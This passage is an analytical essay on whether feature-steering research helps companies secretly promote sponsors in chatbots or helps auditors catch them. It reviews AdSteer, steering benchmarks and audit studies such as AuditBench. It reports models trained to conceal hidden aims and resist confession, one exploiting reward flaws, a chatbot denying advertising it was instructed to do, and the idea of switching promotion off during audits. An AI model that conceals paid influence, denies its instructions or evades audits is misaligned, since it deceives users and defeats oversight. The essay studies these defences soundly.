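p′ = p × eᵇ / (1 − p + p × eᵇ)

With a bias of 2, eᵇ is about 7.39, so a word's probability rises from 2% to 0.148 / 1.128, or about 13%. A probability of 50% rises to 88%, while one of 0.01% rises only to 0.07%. The bias therefore works best on names that already suit the sentence and rarely forces in one that doesn't, which helps the promotion read naturally.

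At each step, a small trained network outputs a strength and a retention factor between 0 and 1. The bias is the strength multiplied by all the earlier retention factors for that name. With a constant strength of 2 and factor of 0.7, the biases would be 2, 1.4, 0.98 and 0.69. AdSteer would then stop adding a bias, because the product of the factors would be 0.24, below its cut-off of 0.3. Lin and colleagues trained the network with a formula that rewards commercially valuable words and penalises large changes to the model's usual choices. The formula values a brand name at 3 and a general category such as "Electronics" at 1.

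Under these rules, the software adds no bias until the model has written the first two tokens of a name by itself, so a name of one or two tokens is never boosted. By the third token, the rest of a long name is usually likely anyway. If "Eight" already has a probability of 95%, a bias of 2 raises it to 99%. On this description, AdSteer can stop the model from garbling a brand name but can't make it mention one.

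Something other than token steering may be causing the names to appear. On the general questions, AdSteer's input was about 236 tokens per question, compared with 23 for a method that began with the question alone. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the extra text describes the advertised products, AdSteer also works partly through its prompt. But a company could easily strengthen the token steering by also boosting the first token of a name, where a jump from 2% to 13% would make a real difference.

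In Lin and colleagues' equations, AdSteer's small network reads the model's last activation to decide how much to change the scores of words, and it changes only those scores. One passage of their paper attributes AdSteer's success to "steering hidden representations", but the equations leave those representations unchanged. AdSteer needs access to the model's internals, as feature steering does, but nobody has to know what any direction in the activation stands for, so it would work just as well if research on interpretable features stopped.

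### What the tests of AdSteer measured

Lin and colleagues tested AdSteer on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using the questions from GEM-Bench. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 90 on six qualities. No people read the answers, and the team acknowledges that human judgements would be stronger evidence. AdSteer used about 22.5% fewer tokens than rewriting and added less than a millisecond per token.

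The most striking result is for trust, where one version of AdSteer scored 83.5 on product searches and the prompt method scored 36.3. But under the judge's instructions, an answer gets the top rating only if users would trust it "without suspecting hidden motives or external drivers", so a perfectly concealed advertisement could outscore an honestly labelled one. The score partly measures how well the promotion is hidden, which is useful to know here but isn't evidence that anyone should trust the answer.

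Length may also explain some of the gap. On product searches, this version of AdSteer produced about 575 tokens per query and the prompt method about 43, so the judge may have been comparing a page of advice with a sentence or two. On the queries about travel, recipes and software, AdSteer's trust score was 72.4, the same as the best rewriting method's.

In one example, a user asked for an explanation of the base rate fallacy and how politicians use it. AdSteer's answer ended with a reading list that included FiveThirtyEight, the sponsor, next to Oxford University Press and the Brookings Institution. A simpler method that inserted the ad without rewriting put a link to FiveThirtyEight in the middle of the explanation, where it was obviously out of place. Lin and colleagues count the reading list as the better result. A reader would probably take FiveThirtyEight's inclusion for the model's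 own suggestion, and it may have been, since the site is a reasonable recommendation. The comparison doesn't include the same model's answer without steering, so it can't show whether the model would have recommended FiveThirtyEight anyway.

Lin and colleagues describe no label for their advertisements, and the sample answers they print don't have one. Hu and colleagues, whose questions they used, had written that such answers require disclosure similar to the "Sponsored" tag in search engines. A label would be easy to add. In the payment scheme proposed for AdSteer, advertisers pay only when the full name appears, so the software has to record every paid mention. The software could use that record to label paid mentions for users, and an investigator inside the company could read it too. Without the record, a user can't tell that a mention is paid, because the name looks like any other word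 and the chatbot has no instruction it could repeat.

### Prompts against features

AdSteer's tests show, at most, that a company can promote names without using features. Features could still work better. The largest comparisons of steering methods measured how well each method gets a model to bring up a chosen subject while still answering the question. An advertiser would want this, although the comparisons didn't involve advertising.

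Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested this with 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. They steered the model towards a concept while it responded to ordinary instructions. An AI judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how relevant it was to the instruction (r) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

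A response with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, as happens when a model talks enthusiastically about the concept but ignores the question.

The table also includes a result from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), which used the same test. LoRA is a form of further training that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

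| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters (layer 20) | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters (layer 20) | Average of four tests in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| Direction trained on examples | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Directions trained to imitate prompts (2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 | – |

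In 2025, prompting beat every other method tested, outperforming SAE features on about 94% of the concepts. The concepts came from the SAE features' own labels, which should have helped the features. Prompting also worked much better on the larger of the two Gemma 2 models, while features improved only slightly. If that pattern continues, the gap would be wider in commercial chatbots, which follow instructions better than either Gemma 2 model, but two sizes of one model aren't enough to establish this.

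LoRA performed much worse than prompting, but it is cheaper than the complaint about retraining implies. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 144 training examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent per concept. The company would also have to pay for the training, but it could afford to make an add-on for a sponsor and discard it when the campaign ended.

### What changed in 2026

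Wu and colleagues thought that poor labels partly explained the weak performance of features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling features with the tags that users give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, rather than asking a language model what each feature meant. They matched each tag, such as "baseball", to features that were active on posts with the tag and inactive on others, kept the best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. These features scored close to LoRA, but still lower than prompts.

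Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the comparison can seem unfair to features, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters for judging how good SAEs are, but a company that wants to sell mattresses has no reason to care. It will instruct the model to promote them, since the model already follows instructions.

Other work has also tried to choose better features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the features with the highest statistical scores, the usual practice, isn't best, because some random selections from among the high scorers did better. *From Input to Output* (2026) filtered features using descriptions of both what activates them and how they affect the output. This improved steering in the smaller Gemma by 23.2% over a baseline of 0.140, a gain of about 0.03. Wu and colleagues got 0.731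 on the same model with a prompt.

The biggest improvement came from studying prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte, who work at Nokia Bell Labs, ran models with and without an instruction and recorded how the instruction changed the activations. It changed them a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token by the same amount. They therefore replaced the usual addition with

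h′ = h + α × g(h) × d

The new part is g(h), a number that a small trained function computes from the activation. It can be zero where the prompt would have had no effect and large where the prompt would have mattered. In the strongest version, Heyman and Vandeputte trained a direction and a function for every layer to make the activations as close as possible to those the prompt would have produced.

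This version beat prompting on both sizes of Gemma, although the smaller one's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. It was less successful at making models follow formatting instructions, such as writing a set number of sections. The larger Gemma followed these instructions 85.7% of the time with a prompt and 71.9% with the best activation method. All of these directions came from training on examples of the wanted behaviour, not from SAE features, and nobody had to discover or label a concept inside the model first.

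Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, then compared 23 methods, including this one. Besides fluency and relevance, they also measured many more side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. On both sizes of Gemma, no activation method beat prompting at getting the concept into the answers without also doing more damage overall. On the larger model, the method that imitates prompts raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but lost an average of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures. This is compatible with its win on AxBench, whose score ignores most of these losses.

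A seller might not mind if a shopping assistant got worse at mathematics, but declines in fluency and relevance would matter more. Yang and colleagues found that these declines tended to be larger when they trained a method in English and tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A company could probably tune a chatbot carefully for one market, but a global chatbot would need much more checking.

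### A dial, no instruction to extract, and control over tone

Someone defending step 4 can accept all these results and argue that AxBench measures the wrong thing. A covert advertiser needs a method that it can adjust finely, that leaves no instruction for a user to extract, and that changes an answer's tone as well as the names in it, but it doesn't need the strongest possible effect. Features might meet all three needs.

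The claim about fine adjustment is the best supported of these. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered four models towards emotions and personality traits. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, changing the requested intensity from medium to high in a prompt with examples raised the share of open-ended answers showing the intended emotion only from 84.6% to 87.3%. Adding a direction to two middle layers gave smoother control. Raising its strength from 3 to 5 increased the share from 50.3% to 74.5%, while fluency fell from 4.8 to 4.3 out of 5. Stronger steering at every layer increased the share to 92.4% but reduced fluency to 2.4.

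Activation steering can adjust the strength of an effect, at least for emotions, with some loss of text quality. Banayeeanzade and colleagues showed this without testing SAE features specifically. In their experiments, further training also gave fairly smooth control, through the number of training steps, and damaged the text less. The bias in token steering is adjustable too, but only for chosen words. A company that cares about its total sales can also adjust the overall effect of a crude instruction by adding it to 10% or 40% of conversations.

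None of these studies measured the advantage of leaving no instruction for the chatbot to reveal. Heyman and Vandeputte mention that attackers can override prompts, but they didn't test whether activation steering holds up better, and overriding a prompt is different from getting the chatbot to reveal it. Further training and token steering leave no instruction behind either, so a company worried that users will extract its instructions already has alternatives to activation steering.

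Control over tone is a better argument, because token steering handles it poorly. To make a rival hotel sound dull, the software would have to adjust the scores of many ordinary words. Activation steering can change the tone of a whole answer, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues found for emotions, but it can also have unintended effects. Steering Llama towards joy made it less likely to correct a false claim in a user's question, which some sellers might welcome, but also more willing to give help it should have refused. Prompts are still a strong alternative, since written instructions were enough to make chatbots praise sponsored books and describe the others flatly in Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

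The most worrying case I can construct from these results uses the method that imitates prompts. A company could write an instruction that subtly favours a sponsor, train directions to reproduce its effect on the activations, and then delete the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte did something similar with sycophancy and two other traits. At the same level of coherence, their directions produced slightly more of these traits than prompts did in two versions of Llama, and clearly more in a Qwen model. They didn't test promotion, and favouring one hotel over another may be harder to imitate than flattery. If it worked, the company could reproduce the instruction's subtle tone and adjust its strength, with no text for anyone to extract. The company wouldn't need a labelled feature to do this, so a restraint only on the search for interpretable features wouldn't cover this method.

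Step 4 is therefore weak for promoting brand names, which companies can already do with prompts, rewriting or token steering. In the earlier inequality, the gap between H₁ and H₀ would be close to zero. There may be a gap for hidden changes of tone, but further training offers most of the same advantages as feature steering, and nobody has compared the two methods on advertising.

A weak method can still add something to a strong one. When Heyman and Vandeputte combined a prompt with activation steering, the larger Gemma's compliance with formatting instructions rose from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. They used trained directions rather than SAE features, and following formatting instructions is very different from selling a hotel room. But a company could combine feature steering with prompts, and restraint could prevent only the harm that steering added to what prompts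 already did.

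## How the same research can expose hidden influence

The main argument for continuing feature research is that it could help catch companies that secretly favour sellers. Even if a paid answer looks like any other, something in the system that wrote it must have tipped the model towards the seller. An auditor with inside access (permission and means to examine the model's weights and activations) might find it. If auditors found it often enough, companies would have more to lose by cheating. Users could then face less covert influence with the research than without it, which would make H₁ lower than H₀ in the earlier inequality.

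### How an auditor would look for a paid preference

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot favours one hotel chain. She writes questions in pairs, each asking for a choice among hotels with the same prices and ratings. One question in each pair includes the suspected chain, and the other replaces it with a similar chain that nobody suspects. She runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer, and uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to convert them into feature levels.

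Many features will differ simply because the model represents the chain's name and what it learned about the chain in training. The auditor can filter out many of these by repeating the comparison with a dozen other chains and keeping only the features that stand out for the suspected one. If she has a copy of the model from before the suspected deal, she can run the same questions through that too. She then looks among the remaining features for ones tied to the chain, to praise or to persuasion. She shouldn't rely on their labels, because these are often wrong and because a feature can influence the model's output on subjects that seem unrelated to it, as Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise*.

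Say she finds a feature for warm praise that averages 6 when the suspected chain is in the question and 2 when a similar chain replaces it. This doesn't yet show that the feature affects the recommendation. To test that, she clamps the feature to its ordinary level:

h' = h + (2 − 6)d = h − 4d

Setting the feature far below 2 would be a worse test, because the model might then describe every hotel less favourably or write badly.

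She then asks the questions a few thousand times with and without the change. If the chain is the top choice in 30% of the ordinary answers and 13% of the changed ones, the feature probably accounts for much of the model's preference for the chain. Turning down unrelated features by the same amount should leave the chain's share near 30%. She should also check rival chains, because if turning the feature down makes the model less likely to recommend any hotel, the feature reflects general enthusiasm for hotels.

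Even a clear result wouldn't show that anyone had paid for the preference. A preference acquired unintentionally in training, as the one for Brooks running shoes probably was, could look the same inside the model as one a sponsor paid for. The auditor would still need a contract, training records or a change between model versions that the company can't explain.

Feature steering should be easier to find than a trained preference if the auditor can record activations from the live chatbot. She runs the same text through the stored model, which has no steering, and subtracts its activations from the live ones. In the earlier toy model, the live activation would be (4, 6) and the stored model's (1, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which is 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the company steers by plain addition, the difference at the steered layer is the same on every steered token. If it uses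 clamping, the difference varies in size but stays along the same line.

An auditor can do the subtraction without understanding features. Interpretability helps afterwards, when the auditor has to work out what the direction does. An auditor who can read the system prompt also doesn't need an SAE to find an instruction to praise a hotel. The case for feature research as a defence therefore rests mostly on detecting promotion that a company has trained into the weights, where there is no instruction to read and nothing to subtract.

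### Searching for aims that researchers planted

Researchers have tested this kind of search by training a model to have a hidden aim and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to aim at exploiting flaws in how training scored its answers, and to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams found it. That is encouraging, but a test with four teams and one aim is too small to establish how often such searches succeed.

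For a larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The team used two methods to train each behaviour, either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them evasive answers alone or by penalising confessions as well, so each behaviour appears in four models.

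The investigator was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the altered model and set that model's system prompt, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every combination of altered model and tool.

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools worked on text and didn't touch the activations. In each, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the altered model:

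- Continuing raw text outside the chat format raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- Writing the user's next message instead of the assistant's raised it to 53.2%.
- Completing an answer whose opening words were already fixed raised it to 51.6%.

The five tools that use the model's internals did worse. They included SAE features, two kinds of steering and a separate model trained to describe activations in words. The table shows their average effect on the success rate, compared with chat alone.

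| How the behaviour was trained in | How the model learned not to confess | Change with inside tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Evasive answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing it | Evasive answers and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Evasive answers and penalties | −3.8 points |

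SAE features gave little benefit in any of the four groups, though they helped in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation, and chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, the investigator saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs, but two of the text tools succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on programming tests. The SAE turned up a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

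Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort following these up. An auditor who steers a chatbot to find out whether somebody has paid to influence its answers could easily get a false confession too.

These results weaken the argument that feature research should continue because SAEs will catch hidden promotion. Still, an auditor looking for a sponsor would have some advantages over Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator. That investigator could see features only from a fixed set of 50 general questions, whereas an auditor who suspects a hotel chain would ask about hotels. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that confirming a suspicion is much easier than forming the right one, and a commercial auditor can start from a list of advertisers. Knowing who benefits also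 helps when the auditor can only ask the model questions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that questioning missed a narrow planted loyalty when auditors didn't know whom it served, and only sometimes exposed it when they did.

However, AuditBench may make hidden behaviours too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave unusually clear signs in its activations. A company that mixed examples favouring a sponsor into the rest of a model's training might leave fainter signs.

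Although the text tools succeeded, the public might not be able to do the same audit. A chatbot's users usually can't replace its system prompt, choose the opening words of its answer or have it continue raw text outside the chat format. An auditor would need the company's permission for much of this, even without examining the model's activations.

### The missing test on a seller

No published experiment seems to have planted a preference for a paying seller in a model and then searched for it with tools that examine the model's internals. AuditBench comes close with two of its behaviours. One is a subtle bias towards self-promotion, which the investigator reliably found through chat alone because it showed up in ordinary answers. The other is a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests rather than to a seller, and it appears only in discussions of policy.

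Other work has similar limits. *DarkBench* (2025) tests whether a model favours its own maker's brand, for instance by asking which AI model is the most advanced, but it examines only the model's answers, not its activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses activations, but none of the four behaviours its team planted is commercial. They include quoting Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, and a political slant that appears only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position.

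The closest test of a planted commercial aim uses only the models' answers. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) used prompts, not training, to make small models promote Mercedes whenever someone asked about cars, or Lenovo whenever someone asked about laptops. They then gave other AI models 400 question-and-answer pairs, half with promotional answers, and asked them to spot the promotion.

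| Judge | Missed promotion, told what to look for | False alarms, told what to look for | Missed promotion, general warning | False alarms, general warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32.0% | 13.0% | 3.5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.0% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 0% | 83.0% |
| o3 | 64.0% | 8.5% | 44.0% | 11.0% |

All four judges missed more of the promotion with a description of commercial manipulation than with only a general warning about hidden aims. The description may have made them stricter about what counts, since three of them also raised far fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, still missed half the promotion when it had the description. The promotion was meant to be obvious, and when three people checked a sample of 40 answers, their majority verdict was right for 95% of them.

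False alarms are a bigger problem when promotion is rare. Suppose a sponsor has changed 100 of 10,000 answers. Claude Opus 4, when told what to look for, would catch about 83 of them but also flag about 1,436 of the 9,900 unchanged answers, so only about one in 18 flagged answers would be sponsored. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that this kind of auditing can't yet support a ban on manipulative AI, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act.

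That conclusion seems right for single answers, but an auditor can also change the question and see whether the recommendation changes. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) used this method with system prompts that hinted at sponsorship of a flight costing roughly twice as much as the alternative. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to 0%.

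An auditor could ask the same question both ways and treat a large gap as a warning sign, without inside access. A shopper could also ask for the table. The method probably works best when the sponsored product is worse on something a table can show, like price. It may do little about a chatbot that describes one of two equally priced hotels warmly and the other flatly, because the two hotels would look the same in the table. The company could also train the chatbot to favour the sponsor after making the table.

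Tests of answers can therefore catch some promotion already, so the case for feature research has to rest on the promotion they miss. They seem most likely to miss gentle changes of tone, but nobody has shown that tools that examine a model's internals would find these either. A team could test this fairly easily by repeating the AuditBench procedure with models trained to promote one hotel chain, and asking investigators to identify the chain with and without access to the models' activations. Until somebody does this, the claim that feature research will expose hidden promotion is a reasonable guess based on other kinds of hidden behaviour.

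### Whether steering leaves traces in the text

If steering left a recognisable trace in what a chatbot writes, outsiders might be able to detect the steering from the text. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) tested something similar in *LLM Self-Recognition*, where they tried to mark AI-generated text so that people could later tell which copy of a model had written it.

Ardoin and colleagues took two identical copies of a model and steered each along its own random direction. Each direction was a list of numbers, 99.7% of them zero, which they multiplied by 5 and added to the activations at a middle layer. Both copies then answered the same 1,000 prompts. To identify which copy had written a text, the researchers ran it through the original, unsteered model and recorded the activations. A small network trained on texts labeled by source then predicted the source at each token, and they took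 the majority prediction as the answer for the whole text.

For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, this method identified the right copy 99.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After another AI model rewrote the texts several sentences at a time, accuracy was still 89.3%. The trace was weaker in smaller models.

A simpler method needed no training. It used the cosine similarity between an activation a and a candidate direction v:

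cos(a, v) = (a · v) / (|a| × |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator divides out the lengths, so the result measures only how closely the two vectors point the same way. Each token counts as one vote for the direction it matches better, and the majority decides the result for the whole text. Single tokens were correct 62.9% of the time and whole texts 84.6%. If the votes were independent, a majority of several hundred would almost never be wrong, so the errors must tend to occur together in the same texts.

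This shows that steering can leave detectable traces in a model's text, but it falls far short of detecting a sponsor. The researchers knew both directions in advance, whereas an outside auditor wouldn't know which direction a company was using or whether it was steering at all. An auditor would find it more useful to tell steered text from unsteered text, which Ardoin and colleagues describe as harder than telling two steered copies apart.

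The directions were also random and meant to avoid the concepts the model normally uses, whereas a hotel chain would pay for a direction with a meaning, such as luxury. If somebody ran text from a model steered towards luxury through the model again, the activations would presumably point towards luxury, but so would the activations from any honest description of an expensive hotel.

The method also needs inside access, because someone has to run the text through the model that wrote it or a closely related one. When the text came from a different family of models, its results were no better than chance. A member of the public with saved answers from a commercial chatbot could not check them this way unless the company had published the weights.

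Asking the chatbot whether somebody is steering it would be much simpler, but a denial would be weak evidence. Tang and colleagues' chatbot denied advertising while following instructions to advertise, and Sheshadri and colleagues easily trained models to confess less. An admission wouldn't settle much either, given the false confessions in AuditBench.

### The defender's advantage, and who the defender is

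In an online essay on dual-use research, Marius Hobbhahn argues that interpretability, used correctly, should do much more to make AI systems safe than to make them more powerful. He compares it to research on walls, which mostly helps defenders, and contrasts it with research on making viruses more capable, which mostly helps attackers. He thinks this safety advantage is clearer for general methods of understanding a model than for close study of one phenomenon, and he accepts that some results are risky enough to share only with a select group.

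Hobbhahn was weighing safety against the risk of speeding up AI progress, but his test also seems a good one for commercial influence, where the question is whether better feature research would help the seller or the auditor more. A company that wants to promote a hotel chain can already use prompts, which usually steer better than SAE features. An auditor searching for a preference trained into the weights has no such easy substitute. On this reasoning the auditor gains more, although AuditBench suggests that the gain from SAEs is currently small.

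The advantage wouldn't extend to every project. General methods for reading activations would help an auditor examine any model, but research on promoting a brand through its feature without annoying users would mostly help sellers. Sharing risky results only with a select group could also backfire. If the group were mainly researchers at AI companies, the results would reach the firms with a motive to misuse them but not the auditors who might catch them.

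The strongest objection is that the company that might steer its chatbot for a seller also controls the weights, the activations and the software around them, so it can decide whether anyone else inspects them. Better tools for reading a model won't expose such a company if no one else can use them.

The earlier comparison between the gain from cheating and the cost of exposure shows how much this matters. Let a be the chance that an independent auditor gets inside access, q the chance that this auditor then finds the promotion, and s the chance that it comes out some other way when there is no such audit, for example through a leak. The chance of exposure is

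p = a × q + (1 − a) × s

Feature research mainly raises the chance that an auditor with access to a model will detect hidden influence. Suppose better tools double that chance from 30% to 60%, and the chance of detection without access is 2%. If half of all companies let auditors in, the overall chance of detection rises from 16% to 31%. If only one in twenty does, it rises from 3.4% to 4.9%. If none does, it stays at 2% however good the tools become. Companies that cheat are also the least likely to invite an auditor, so the share of them that grant access is probably lower than the average for all companies.

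The auditor also has to see the right part of the system. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) points out that commercial bias isn't built into a model's weights as social bias is, and that it can shift over time. A copy of the weights is therefore much less useful than access to the live chatbot:

| How the company promotes the seller | With a copy of the weights | With access to the running system |
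|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing to find | The auditor can read the instruction |
| Rewriting finished answers | Nothing to find | The auditor can compare drafts with answers |
| Token steering | Nothing to find | The auditor can compare the scores of words |
| Feature steering | Nothing to find | The auditor can compare activations |
| Further training | The preference is there but hard to recognise | The same |

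Publishing a model's weights lets anyone study the model for hidden influence, but a business that runs it can still add a prompt or steer its features without changing those weights.

Even with access to the running system, an auditor could miss the promotion if the company turned it off during the audit. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The auditor could guard against this by collecting the answers ordinary users receive and checking whether the system she inspected recommends the same hotels equally often. A large difference would suggest that the company had shown her a different system from the one the public uses.

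The defence has some value even without outsiders. A company might want to find a bias it never intended, or to stop sellers who plant promotional text for its chatbot to read, and it has the access it needs to look for both. An honest safety team could also discover hidden influence that the advertising department had arranged, but its members would then have to persuade their employer to stop or tell someone outside.

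When a company means to deceive its users, the argument for continuing the research depends on someone independent being able to inspect the live system. The company is unlikely to allow this unless the law requires it or its customers insist. Without that access, better feature tools would give the company slightly finer control while its chance of being caught stayed about the same.

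## What restraint would ask of researchers and what it would cost

If companies refuse to admit auditors, that may be a reason to restrain feature research, but most forms of restraint would do more to stop a university lab than a company that wants to use a model to sell hotel rooms. Restraint could range from posting a paper six months late to closing down a field.

### Five kinds of restraint

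| Restraint | Who has to comply | What it would block | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the work | Every research group, including those inside AI companies | New ways to find and steer features | Everything already published, and other methods such as prompts |
| Keeping results private | Researchers and their employers | Outsiders learning new methods | A company using what its own staff discover |
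| Withholding trained SAEs and code | Teams that train SAEs on open models | A cheap start for small companies and for auditors | SAEs already released, and anyone who can pay to train one |
| Delaying release | Researchers, perhaps with journals | Use by outsiders during the delay | All use afterwards |
| Publishing on reading but not on writing | Researchers, and firms that sell steering as a service | Better steering methods | Steering with a direction found for reading |

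Only a complete halt to this research would bind the companies that matter most, and it would be the hardest restraint to get agreement on. Researchers at AI companies would have to give up studying their own products. If only universities stopped, the work would continue at the companies with the strongest commercial motive. Even a universal halt would come late, because the basic steering equation is a single addition that anyone can look up.

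Secrecy is easier to arrange but seems to restrict the wrong people. A company that steers its own model can use its staff's unpublished results, while an auditor at a consumer group has to rely on published research. Secrecy would also hide what the company can do. The public knows that a feature can take over a chatbot's advice because Anthropic published the method behind Golden Gate Claude and put the model online. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) similarly argues that openness in AI research lets outsiders see something of the projects inside AI labs, and that nobody could hold the labs accountable without this.

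Withholding trained SAEs would matter mainly for open models. An SAE is trained on the activations of one particular model, so an SAE for a closed commercial chatbot is of little use to anyone who can't run that chatbot. For open models, many SAEs have already been released. When Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared ways of learning features in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, they could use released SAEs for ten models from seven developers, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Nobody can recall those. Withholding future SAEs would make it somewhat harder for a small company to compete with its rivals, but it would also make independent checks more expensive. Ronge and colleagues discovered that a supposed coffee feature also responded to coffins by testing SAEs that other people had published. A company that wanted to sell coffee could have discovered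 this from its own sales figures without disclosing it.

Delaying publication helps only if somebody uses the time. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news, and it then released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show how easy it was. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, and he criticised OpenAI for waiting several. The software firm needs that month to write a fix. With hidden promotion, the firm that could make the fix is the one under suspicion, so a delay would be worthwhile only if researchers gave auditors the results early and let them prepare tests. A delay would not help against a company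 whose own team wrote the paper.

### An older argument about publishing

Interpretability researchers have argued for years about whether to keep their findings secret. They worry that understanding models better will help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to make them safe. This concern is unrelated to commercial influence.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, supports interpretability research. But in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he encourages researchers to keep private any insight that could significantly advance what AI can do. He would like people at different organisations to form a network in which they share findings freely and commit not to use them to advance AI's abilities. He admits that secrecy slows research. He guesses that the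 field isn't close to dangerous insights yet and still needs to grow in the open, but that it will have to go private before it succeeds well enough to matter. He also thinks that people who want more secrecy should worry first about research that openly aims at more powerful models.

For a while this worry had no example. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses one, a December 2022 paper known as "Hungry Hungry Hippos", or H3. The paper proposed a language model design that handles long texts more efficiently, and its reasoning drew partly on an Anthropic paper about how models pick up patterns from earlier in a text. The team behind a later design, Hyena, credited the same Anthropic paper. The post concludes that probably neither design will speed up AI much, but that the risk of publishing deserves to be taken more seriously than before. One commenter replied that other researchers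 had credited interpretability for improvements, but that as far as they knew, none of those gains had lasted as models got larger. Another responded that interpretability had done just as little to make models safer.

Researchers in this debate also disagree about what to do with a risky result. Some would show it to a few trusted people first and publish everything else. Others think that anyone with a result too dangerous to publish should usually have chosen a different project.

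One commenter's reply to Soares also applies well to hidden selling. The commenter argues that much of interpretability is toolmaking, and that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small things. In the commenter's view, people who underestimate the harm of secrecy picture interpretability as a theory that somebody will solve with one big insight. The commenter would accept AI advancing six months faster in exchange for a world where everybody can look inside their models fairly easily. An auditor examining a hotel-booking assistant would need that kind of software, preferably already debugged, and a small private network is unlikely to produce it.

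Soares's network applies less well to commercial influence. A company could keep a promise not to advance AI's abilities and still use everything it learned from the network to sell hotel rooms. Members would instead have to make a promise about commercial use, which a researcher usually can't make on behalf of an employer. Soares is also weighing the drawbacks of secrecy against a catastrophe that nobody could undo, whereas biased advice about hotels, or even mortgages, is a smaller harm that a government can act on after discovering it. Secrecy would therefore be worthwhile here only if its drawbacks were much smaller.

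The two worries even apply to different papers. In the discussion of H3, one critic of open-ended interpretability recommends focusing on what models value and how to influence it, because such work is unlikely to make models more capable. The critic's favourite example is activation addition, the method that Turner and colleagues used to turn "I hate you" into a declaration of love. This advice is sensible for someone afraid of more powerful AI, but for someone afraid of hidden selling, research on changing what a model favours is about the worst kind. A more efficient way to process long texts, by contrast, is harmless to that person. A rule written to keep AI from becoming more powerful would therefore leave public many of the papers that raise concerns about hidden selling.

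### Who gains from a published method

Shevlane and Dafoe considered the wider question of when publishing research helps people who misuse it more than people who defend against misuse. They noticed that AI researchers often borrowed answers from computer security, where publishing a flaw often does help the defenders. A software firm can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to every user, but AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary human habits. In one example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications will do more to promote misuse than to prevent it, leaving aside the other benefits of open science.

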